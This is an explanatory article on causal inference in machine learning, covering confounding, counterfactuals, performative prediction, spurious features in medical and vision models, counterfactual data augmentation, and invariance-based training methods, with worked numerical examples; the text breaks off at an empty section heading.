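# Causal and associational reasoning in machine learning, and counterfactual data augmentation

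## The difference between association, intervention and counterfactual

Most machine-learning systems that classify or forecast learn from examples. Each example pairs features (the words of a review, the entries in a hospital file) with a label (positive or negative, survived or died), and training adjusts the model until it predicts the label well from the features. The examples usually come from observational data, which are records of what happened while nobody was running an experiment. A model trained on such records learns which features go with which labels, but this does not teach it what would happen to the label if someone changed a feature. The effect of changing a feature can differ from the association in size and even in direction.

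Causal inference is the study of what happens when someone changes something. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists developed much of it. Machine-learning researchers use it to explain why accurate predictors mislead, and have also drawn from it a possible remedy. They add copies of training examples in which someone has changed one chosen aspect, and the originals and edited copies together are called counterfactually augmented data. Both the explanation and the remedy depend on the distinction between questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals.

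### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised much of the notation now in use. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions by whether answering them requires seeing, doing or imagining.

An **association** is what you can infer about one variable from the value of another in data collected without intervening. Statisticians write it P(Y | X), the probability of Y given X. In Pearl's example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to also buy floss, which you can work out from receipts.

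An **intervention** sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when X is set this way. For example, a shop might want to know how doubling its price would affect sales. Past receipts may include days when the price was high, but the shop had reasons for charging more on those days, and customers may respond differently when those reasons are absent.

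A **counterfactual** describes how a particular case would have turned out if one thing about it had been different. For example, to answer "Did the aspirin stop my headache?", we take as given that I took the aspirin and the headache went away, and consider what would have happened that same afternoon without the pill. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically forward-looking and counterfactual questions as typically backward-looking.

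Pearl ranks association, intervention and counterfactual from lowest to highest. Anyone who can answer questions at one level can also answer those at the levels below, but not necessarily those above. Pearl places supervised learning, the fitting of labels to features described above, at the lowest level, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), a recent restatement of the ranking, does the same. His reason is that a system that optimises some property of the observed data has only associations to work with, whatever its training objective and however sophisticated it is.

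Two variables can be strongly associated even when intervening on one does not change the other. *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), gives the example of an espresso machine with a gauge that tracks the pressure in the boiler. The reading predicts the pressure very well, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure.

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

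In the gauge example, we add to the data the knowledge that pressure moves the needle and not the reverse. A causal graph records such knowledge. Its nodes are variables, its arrows run from causes to effects, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on another, while an arrow means only that it may have some, perhaps weakly.

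A structural causal model puts an equation behind each node. Take a hospital where severity of illness (S) affects both whether doctors give a treatment (T) and whether the patient dies (Y), and where the treatment too affects death:

S = f_S(U_S)
T = f_T(S, U_T)
Y = f_Y(S, T, U_Y)

The U terms stand for everything the model leaves out, such as a doctor's mood or a patient's genes. Each equation describes how the variable on its left gets its value, so it cannot be rearranged like an equation in school algebra. The intervention do(T = 1) replaces the equation for T with T = 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrow from severity to treatment. The procedure assumes that overriding one mechanism does not change the others. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls equations with this property autonomous.

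### One thousand patients

Suppose the hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors give the treatment mostly to the severe cases.

| | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild (500) | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Treated patients die more often than untreated patients, 25% against 18%. Yet among both severe and non-severe cases, the treated die less often. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because four in five treated patients are severe cases, compared with only one in five untreated patients. Severity is a **confounder** here, a common cause of two variables that makes them associated.

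To find out what would happen if the hospital treated everyone, one needs the death rate of treated patients in each group, weighted by how many patients of that kind there are in the whole hospital and not by how many the doctors chose to treat. This is the back-door adjustment formula:

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_s P(Y | T = t, S = s) · P(S = s)

The estimated death rate is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5% if everyone is treated and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30% if no one is. Treating everyone would therefore save 125 lives per thousand people, even though the treatment looked harmful.

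The name comes from the graph. A back-door path is a route from treatment to death that starts with an arrow pointing *into* treatment, in this case from treatment back to severity and on to death. Such a path carries association without any effect of the treatment, and comparing only patients of equal severity blocks it. Pearl's general rule is to adjust for a set of variables that blocks every back-door path and contains no effect of the treatment. (The formula also needs some treated and some untreated patients in every group, or there is nothing to compare.)

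The figures of 17.5% and 30% therefore depend on the assumption that severity is the only confounder. If the doctors also favoured younger patients, and younger patients survive more often anyway, then both figures are wrong. We can't check this from the records because, as Pearl notes of this case, the assumptions in a graph of three variables with an arrow between every pair have no testable consequences. The reliability of the answer therefore depends on the knowledge used to draw the graph.

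Numbers like these also occur outside contrived tables. Epidemiologists speak of confounding by indication when doctors' reasons for treating a patient also affect the outcome. Rojanaworarit (2020), in *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox*, simulated 320 patients with chronic lung disease, of whom the sicker were more likely to get a flu vaccine. Overall, 47.5% of the vaccinated patients caught a respiratory infection, compared with 40% of the unvaccinated. But the vaccinated had lower infection rates both among patients with milder disease (15% compared with 30%) and among those with severe disease (58% compared with 70%).

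### Why a held-out test set does not help

Machine-learning models are usually tested on data held back from training. Suppose the hospital holds back 200 records at random. On average they will contain 100 treated patients, 25 of whom died, and 100 untreated patients, 18 of whom died. A model whose only input is whether a patient was treated will have learned to predict death rates of 25% and 18%, which match the test records. These predictions are correct for patients whom these doctors treat in their usual way. But if someone took them as advice and stopped the treatment, the hospital's death rate would rise from 21.5% to 30%. The test would not reveal this, because none of its records come from a hospital that had stopped the treatment.

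Adding severity to the model does not remove the difficulty, because test scores don't show whether to compare patients within severity groups. *Causal inference*, a book review subtitled "so much more than statistics", describes two drug studies with identical numbers. When the patients are divided by sex, one should compare within the groups, but when they are divided by blood pressure after treatment, one should not, because a change in blood pressure is part of what the drug does. Similarly, if "severe" in the hospital's table instead meant that the patient developed a complication after the decision to treat, and nothing confounded treatment and death, then the treatment would raise the complication rate from 20% to 80%. The crude death rates of 25% with treatment and 18% without it would reflect its true effect, and the hospital ought to stop using it. The counts are the same under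 either meaning of "severe", so every model gets the same test score, but the right decision is reversed.

### What else makes observational data messy

Besides confounding, records can mislead through **selection**, an association created by which cases enter the data. For example, a registry compiled from the treatment ward's admission list and the town's death certificates would contain all 500 treated patients but only the 90 untreated patients who died. Its death rate would be 25% with treatment and 100% without it, and adjusting for severity would not change the 100%, since every untreated patient in the registry is dead. Pearl illustrates selection with two independent coin tosses. If we know that at least one coin came up tails, learning that the first was heads tells us that the second was tails. Missing data can cause the same problem when the gaps depend on the values, as when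 patients drop out of a study because they feel worse.

**Measurement error** is a gap between a variable and its record. Suppose the clerks enter the wrong severity for one patient in five, at random. The analyst adjusts for recorded severity, following the formula to the letter, and gets 23.0% deaths if everyone has the treatment and 21.2% if no one does. The treatment looks harmful again. Each recorded group is still a mixture of severe and mild patients, with more severe ones among the treated, so part of the confounding survives the adjustment. (Errors in features also shift the weights that a classifier learns, which matters for the edited texts to come.)

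Real records tend to have all of these faults together, and the faults are not obvious. Rojanaworarit lists the textbook signs of a confounder: it is associated with the outcome, unevenly distributed between the groups, and not an effect of the exposure. The first two can be checked in a table. The third is a causal claim, and Pearl concludes that statistical methods alone can neither detect confounding nor correct it. A randomised trial deals with confounding by physically carrying out the intervention. It assigns treatment at random, so severity no longer affects who gets it.

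### What would have happened to one patient

Even a perfect trial leaves counterfactual questions open, such as whether a severely ill woman who received the treatment and died would have lived without it.

In both of the following models, each severe patient has a hidden number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that represents the bodily factors that determine the outcome. In model A, patients die untreated if U is below 0.5 and die under treatment if U is below 0.3. In model B, they die untreated if U is below 0.5 but die under treatment if U is above 0.7. Both models give death rates of 50% without treatment and 30% with it, so no trial, however large, could distinguish them.

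Kaddour and colleagues describe three standard steps for computing a counterfactual: infer the hidden terms from what happened, change the equation for the variable in question, and compute the new outcome. In model A, the woman's death under treatment means that her U was below 0.3, so she would also have died without it. In model B, her death means that her U was above 0.7, so she would have lived without the treatment. The probability that the treatment killed her is therefore 0 in model A and 1 in model B. *Bounding the Probabilities of Benefit and Harm Through Sensitivity Parameters and Proxies* (2023) uses the usual name for this quantity, the probability of necessity, and notes that data do not in general determine it.

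For the hospital as a whole, the two interventional death rates determine only the difference between the number of patients the treatment saves and the number it kills. The treatment might save 125 patients in a thousand and kill none, or save 300 and kill 175, or anything in between. The rates can still partly answer some questions about individuals. Of every 100 severe patients, 50 die untreated and 30 die treated, so the treatment must be able to save at least 20 of the 50. A severe patient who died untreated therefore had at least a 40% chance of surviving with treatment. Tian and Pearl derived the tightest limits of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). They showed that the limits narrow when trials are combined with observational records, and that further assumptions can reduce them to a single value. For instance, if the treatment never kills anyone, it saves exactly 125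 patients in a thousand, but the death rates alone can't establish that it never kills anyone.

Records of what people chose for themselves can matter a good deal here. The *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) re-examines an example from Mueller and Pearl in which trial data alone are compatible with no harm to anyone, but adding non-experimental data raises the minimum share harmed to 21%. In the hospital example, such records would add nothing, because the doctors' choices among patients of equal severity are assumed to be as good as random.

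### Spurious features and two kinds of edit

Text and image classifiers have the same problem as the hospital. Photographs of seagulls usually show a beach, so a model may learn to recognise the bird by the sand. Researchers call such a feature spurious, but they don't all define the word the same way. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) use it for an association that comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from any direct or indirect causal path between feature and label.

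Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, add selection as a source of spurious correlation and leave the analyst some judgement about which correlations count as spurious. They consider a model that predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful. Book reviews might be both more cheerful and more often marked helpful, in which case product type confounds the two. But enthusiastic reviewers may also write longer reviews, and the added detail helps readers. Under Kaushik and colleagues' definition, this second link between cheerfulness and helpfulness is causal and so not spurious. For Veitch and colleagues, whether it is spurious depends on what the model is for. They call a correlation "purely spurious" only when the attribute and the part of the text it does not influence together contain all the information the text provides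 about the label.

As a working definition, a **spurious feature** predicts the label in the training data because of confounding or selection, and may not predict it elsewhere. A **robust feature** has the same relation to the label across all the settings considered. Robustness therefore depends on which settings are considered, and a feature that is robust across hospitals in one country may not be robust in another country.

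Counterfactual augmentation tries to break spurious associations by editing examples. An editor takes an original, called the seed example, and writes a copy that differs in one chosen respect. A **label-flipping edit** is a minimal change that makes a different label correct. One of Kaushik and colleagues' editors changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the star rating to match, which made the review positive but kept it about sport. An **attribute-flipping edit** changes something that should not affect the label, and keeps the label the same. Veitch and colleagues give the example of changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", which is still praise.

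An example shows why either might work. Suppose a training set has 100 horror reviews, 80 of them negative, and 100 romance reviews, 20 of them negative. If we edit a copy of every review slightly so that its label flips, and add the copies to the set, each genre has 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, so genre no longer predicts the label. If we instead swap the genre in each copy and keep the label, each genre again has 100 negative and 100 positive reviews.

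The edits are meant to be counterfactual. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference with pictures, where intervening on the background gives a new photograph of that kind of bird against that kind of background, while the counterfactual is the same photograph with only its background replaced. For text, nobody observes the true counterfactual, which is the review the same author would have written after a better film. An editor's version is a guess at it, and Kaushik and colleagues say they take inspiration from the philosophy of causation without using its mathematics. The two kinds of edit also require different knowledge. Changing an irrelevant attribute requires having thought of that attribute first, whereas an editor who flips the label needs no list of spurious features but must know what makes the label true and leave everything else in the text alone.

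## Accurate predictors that failed when acted on or moved

### Past treatment hidden in the outcome

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Cooper and colleagues published a comparison of the methods in 1997. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened to the most accurate ones. One method produced readable if-then rules, including a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other patients.

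In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia had a below-average death rate because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. But the models were supposed to help decide whom to admit, which depends on how likely asthmatics with pneumonia would be to die if they stayed at home, P(death | asthma, do(home)). The records mostly showed their death rate under intensive care. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of this low rate would have denied them the treatment that caused it.

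The most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature. The AUC, the usual measure of accuracy here, is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers chose logistic regression and never used the networks on patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma was protective, but anyone could see that weight and change it. The researchers could have repaired the networks too, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they worried more about similar patterns they had not thought of. If pregnant women also received prompt care, for example, a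 network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of these patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a model that calculates risk by adding up a separate curve for each feature, which can be plotted and inspected, and terms for a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843, but asthma lowered the predicted risk in this model too. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain apparently did the same, and the researchers suspect the same cause. Predicted risk was also lower for patients whose blood urea hadn't been measured, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

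As with the hospital's records, a held-out test would not reveal the problem. Correcting the asthma curve should even make the test score slightly worse, because asthmatics in the test records did die less often.

### A recorded outcome that stands in for another

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial system that, unlike the pneumonia models, did not predict the outcome that mattered. Hospitals were already using it to score patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

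A hospital with limited places in a programme wants to know which patients would benefit most from it, which is a question about an intervention. Health systems simplify the question by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The developers simplified it further by predicting each patient's health care costs instead of their needs.

Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the resulting bias to unequal access. In their sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average (1.90 versus 1.20) but cost only 12% more ($8,442 versus $7,540 a year). A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic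 conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing the system on new patients' costs would not have revealed the problem, because it predicted costs well. The researchers found the problem only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. A better measure of need corrects only one of the two simplifications. The other, that the sickest patients gain the most from the programme, remains an assumption.

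### Predictions that change what they predict

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this ruled out economic forecasting, since any forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described. A forecast of a traffic jam can turn out wrong because drivers respond by avoiding the road. Other predictions move the outcome closer to what was predicted. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow, a property website whose estimates of house prices affect what the houses sell for.

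Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon performative prediction and gave it a mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for a model with low average error on a fixed distribution of cases. They let the distribution depend on the model in use, and define the performative risk of a model with parameters θ as

PR(θ) = E_{Z ~ D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

where D(θ) is the distribution of cases that arises once people act on the model and ℓ is its error on a case Z. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is well behaved.

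A stable model can still harm the people it describes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) considers a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

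Suppose, for example, that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Survive when all are treated | Survive when only slow-growing tumours are treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing (100 patients) | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing (100 patients) | 40 | 20 |
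| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

For a feature with two values, the AUC here is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of patients who died who had fast-growing ones. Before the change, these shares were 60 of 100 and 60 of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards they were 60 of 80 and 80 of 120, which average 0.71. Using the model caused twenty more deaths within six months, yet its performance improved by the usual measure.

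A helpful policy can also lower the AUC. Suppose the centre had previously treated nobody, then used the model to give radiotherapy to the patients with the worst prognosis. Twenty more patients would survive, and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. An administrator who watched only the AUC would keep the harmful policy and might withdraw the helpful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this affects how to interpret disappointing results, such as those from the 2021 external validation of a widely used commercial sepsis model. A low score after deployment may mean that a model predicts badly, or that doctors acted on its warnings and saved patients.

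Calibration seems to offer a way out. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example only 20% of them do after the change, so a check of calibration would raise an alarm. But the alarm would also sound if the policy had helped. For a group of patients with feature x,

change in survival = (change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment)

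If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the left side must be zero in every group. Then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment makes no difference, so the model was useless for deciding treatment.

If the centre now retrains the model on its new records, the prediction for fast-growing tumours drops to 20%. The new model is calibrated, but the centre still withholds treatment. If the centre treats everyone with a predicted chance of survival above 30%, two different models would each be exactly right. One predicts 40% for these patients, so they are treated and 40% survive, while the other predicts 20%, so they go untreated and 20% survive. The harmful model even has the lower average squared error, 0.20 against 0.24, because an outcome that happens 80% of the time is easier to predict than one that happens 60% of the time. This fits a general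 result in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) that accurate prediction is always achievable, however predictions influence the data, but the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

It is less clear how often this happens in real hospitals. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues support it with proofs and simulations. They assume that the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one, and that the model uses one binary feature. Under these assumptions, harm came with an increase in AUC at ordinary treatment effect sizes, and in some simulations the AUC rose by more than 0.1. However, doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients who are expected to do badly.

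The same problem could arise in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives another hypothetical case, a model that would exclude patients from ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, if their predicted chance of survival is under 10%. Stem-cell transplant recipients might fall below that threshold and then do worse because they never get the machine, and later improvements in the technology would go unnoticed. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, but this leaves less to learn from as more doctors follow the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues would prefer to randomise which caregivers see the predictions and compare how their patients fare, which measures the effect of using the model whether or not its accuracy changes.

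### When a prediction or confounded data will do

Some decisions really do need only a prediction. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast carrying an umbrella with performing a rain dance. If the payoff π depends on an action a and an outcome Y, then a small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂a)

The first term is the action's value given the outcome, Y. An umbrella is useful only if it rains, so deciding whether to carry one requires a forecast. The second term is the value the action adds by changing the outcome. This is zero for an umbrella, which has no effect on the weather, but a rain dance is useful only if it causes rain. The paper's medical example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery is painful and takes months, so the operation is a poor choice for someone who will soon die of something else. A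 good prediction of who will die therefore helps, even if it doesn't explain why.

The same model can suit one decision and be dangerous for another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the pneumonia model is fine for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer estimating deaths under the usual care needs the low figure for asthmatics, which reflects the intensive care they receive. But using that figure to stop paying for their intensive care would be dangerous, just as it would be for a hospital to use it to decide on treatment.

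A prediction is therefore enough to act on if the action doesn't change the predicted outcome, the records measure the outcome that matters, and one knows what the action is worth in each case. Medical risk scores often fail the first condition, because treatment is supposed to change the outcome. People then tend to assume that the effect of treatment rises (or falls) steadily with risk, so that the scores at least rank patients correctly for treatment. This may be true, as with cholesterol-lowering drugs, which should help people at high risk of heart disease the most. In the radiotherapy case, however, the centre wrongly assumed that treatment was most worthwhile for patients with a good prognosis.

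Fernández-Loría and Provost (2025), in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning*, argue that confounded data can be good enough even when a decision depends on a causal effect, because often the decision maker only needs to know whether the effect passes a threshold. For example, if an advertiser gains from showing an advertisement whenever it raises sales by at least 2 points, and estimates the effect at 8 points when it is really 5, the advertiser still makes the right decision by showing it.

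Let h be the true effect for people with certain features, τ the threshold and m = h − τ the margin between them. Let b be the amount by which confounding makes the average estimate fall short of h. A large confounded data set gives estimates with less random error than a small experiment, and γ is the ratio of the two variances. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed and confounding is the only source of bias, the confounded data lead to fewer costly mistakes when

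b/m < 1 − √γ

With an effect of 5 and a threshold of 2, the margin m is 3. If confounding raises the average estimate to 8, b/m is −1, and the confounded data are better whenever they are less noisy than the experiment's, because the bias moves the estimate further above the threshold. If confounding lowers the average estimate to 3.5, b/m is 0.5, and the confounded data are better only if their variance is less than a quarter of the experiment's. If it lowers the average estimate to 1, b/m is 1.33, and the estimate is below the threshold, so more confounded data make the wrong decision more certain.

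The hospital with 1,000 patients belongs in this last group. Treatment raises survival by 12.5 points, but the crude comparison shows a fall of 7. With a threshold of zero, b/m is 19.5/12.5, or 1.56, so more records would not help. Doctors favoured the sickest patients for treatment. Advertisers do roughly the opposite and target people who are likely to buy anyway, which makes advertisements look more effective than they are. This bias is harmless when the advertisement works on the person who sees it, but it also leads advertisers to waste money on other people.

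Fernández-Loría and Provost tested the argument on 7,700 simulated data sets, to which they added confounding of known size. When the confounding cancelled out the average effect and both data sets were equally large, the confounded model did at least as well as the experimental one in only 1.2% of cases. With milder confounding and small experiments it often did as well or better. Experiments also have a cost, because they assign treatment at random to people for whom an existing model might have chosen better. When confounding changed the average effect by half in either direction, an experiment on 4,000 people typically paid off only if there were more than about 120,000 further people to decide about. (This leaves out the data sets in which one option was better whatever the cost.)

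They also used data from a real advertising experiment on nearly 14 million people, in which the advertisement raised visits to a website by 1.03 percentage points. They removed some of the treated people who were least likely to visit and some of the untreated people who were most likely to, then hid the feature they had used to select them. This raised the apparent effect to 4.08 points. Yet a model trained on these distorted data generally chose whom to target better than one trained on an undistorted experiment with 50,000 people, except when the advertiser targeted only a small fraction.

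The researchers introduced the confounding themselves in both tests. In the simulations, they shifted the outcomes of all treated people by the same amount. This is a mild kind of confounding because it doesn't change the order of the effects. Confounding can reverse that order if it is stronger for some people than for others. Fernández-Loría and Provost give conditions under which it does not. In one such case, most people receive the treatment, and those most likely to receive it gain the most from it and would have had better outcomes than others even without it. Their advertising data appeared to fit this case, but they warn that passing such checks cannot prove that a model is reliable.

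It is reasonable to act on existing records when there is good reason to believe that the bias in the estimate favours the right decision, or is small compared with the gap between the estimate and the decision threshold. An experiment is worth running when the bias could put the estimate on the wrong side of that threshold, or when many later decisions will depend on the answer. Even a small experiment helps check a model trained on the records, because the size of the bias can't be determined from the records alone.

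### Data from a new source

Even when a decision needs only a prediction, the prediction must be accurate for the cases where it is used. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.93 on held-out images from the same two systems, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

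Other networks correctly identified which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, which looks different from one hospital to another. Recognising the hospital system helps predict pneumonia, because the disease is about thirty times as common in one system as in the other. The researchers found that a rule that scores each image only by the pneumonia rate of its hospital system has an AUC of 0.86 on the pooled images. In Indiana its AUC would be 0.5, because all the images come from one place and would get the same score.

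*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) trained a classifier to identify animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background and often show the same species. The classifier mislabelled about 19% of new pictures from cameras used in training and about 41% of pictures from other cameras. Cropping the pictures to the animal, which removed most of the background, reduced these error rates to about 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting, camera angle and the background left inside the crop may have contributed to the remaining gap.

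In text data, the source can include the people who wrote the examples. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build a large data set called SNLI, researchers showed paid workers a photograph's caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. A reader should not be able to tell whether "Nobody is outside" contradicts a premise without reading the premise. But *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that was given only the hypotheses and chose the right label 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

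*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced such results to the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, workers often wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping. To write something that followed from it, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". When the researchers kept only the test examples that a hypothesis-only model got wrong, the accuracy of three leading NLI models fell from about 85% to about 70%. Part of the drop is to be expected, since examples that one model gets wrong may be harder for other reasons too. Still, the full test set had made the models look better at comparing sentences than they were, because workers with the same habits had written both the training and the test examples.

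## Training for relations that hold everywhere, 2016 to 2021

The pneumonia networks did worse in Indiana because some relations they had learned held only in the pooled training images. When training data come from several sources, researchers can look for such relations in advance by checking which ones change between sources.

Structural causal models explain why some relations should not change. Moving to another hospital is like intervening on some of the model's equations. A new scanner changes how the images are produced, and different doctors change who gets treated. If the equation for the label stays the same, so does the label's distribution given its direct causes, however much the rest of the system changes. The label's relation to its effects, or to variables that only share a cause with it, may well change. Researchers call each source or setting an environment.

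### Testing every set of features

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into invariant causal prediction, a procedure for finding direct causes. For every possible set of features, the analyst fits a linear regression of the label on that set and tests whether the weights and the error variance are the same in all environments. The procedure reports the features that belong to every set that passes.

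Suppose, for example, that we want to predict a river's level from rainfall and the reading on a gauge. Rain raises the river, and the river moves the gauge:

level = rainfall + other influences
reading = level + gauge error

The other influences and the gauge error each have a variance of 1. Rainfall has a variance of 1 in the first year and 4 in the second, and the two years are our environments.

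| Features used | Weights, year 1 | Weights, year 2 | Error variance, years 1 and 2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | No |
| Rainfall | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| Reading | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

Two sets of variables pass, rainfall alone and rainfall with the gauge reading, so the procedure reports rainfall, the only variable in both. The second set passes because nobody changed the gauge in either year. If someone installs a worse gauge, with an error variance of 4, the best weights become 0.8 for rainfall and 0.2 for the reading. A model that kept the old weights would then have an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for rainfall alone. But as long as nothing changes, using the gauge halves the error variance, so a model that relies only on causes is less accurate.

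If each test rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature the procedure reports is a direct cause. The procedure reports only features that belong to every set that passed, so it can report a false cause only if the test rejected the set of true causes.

The analyst must know which environment each example comes from, but not what changed between environments. With only one environment, the procedure has nothing to compare, so even the empty set passes and the procedure reports no causes. More varied environments let it report more causes. An analyst with a single data set can create environments by splitting it on a variable that the label does not affect, such as one recorded before the label.

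The guarantee requires that no environment changes the equation that determines the label and, in the main version, that no hidden variable affects both the label and the features. The procedure also has to examine every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. It is therefore of little use for photographs, which have thousands of pixels as features and in which no single pixel causes the label.

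### Learning a representation that is stable

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn suitable features instead of choosing among given ones. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in a second set from another country. Pasture predicts cows in both sets, but not equally well, whereas the shape of a cow should predict them equally well anywhere. The method therefore looks for a representation Φ, a function that turns each photograph into a few numbers, such that the same classifier w on top of it is the best one in every environment. With R_e as the average error in environment e, the objective is

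minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,
where w must minimise R_e(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

This is hard to compute, because checking each candidate Φ means solving a further minimisation problem for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ] over Φ

Here Φ makes the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies it. The derivative is zero in an environment if scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error there. λ determines how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training.

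To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

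| | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

With ordinary training, the network relied mostly on colour and failed when the relation reversed. With the penalty, it did nearly as well as a network trained on the images without colour. The training data specified which environment each image came from, but did not identify colour as the problem.

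### When the penalty fails

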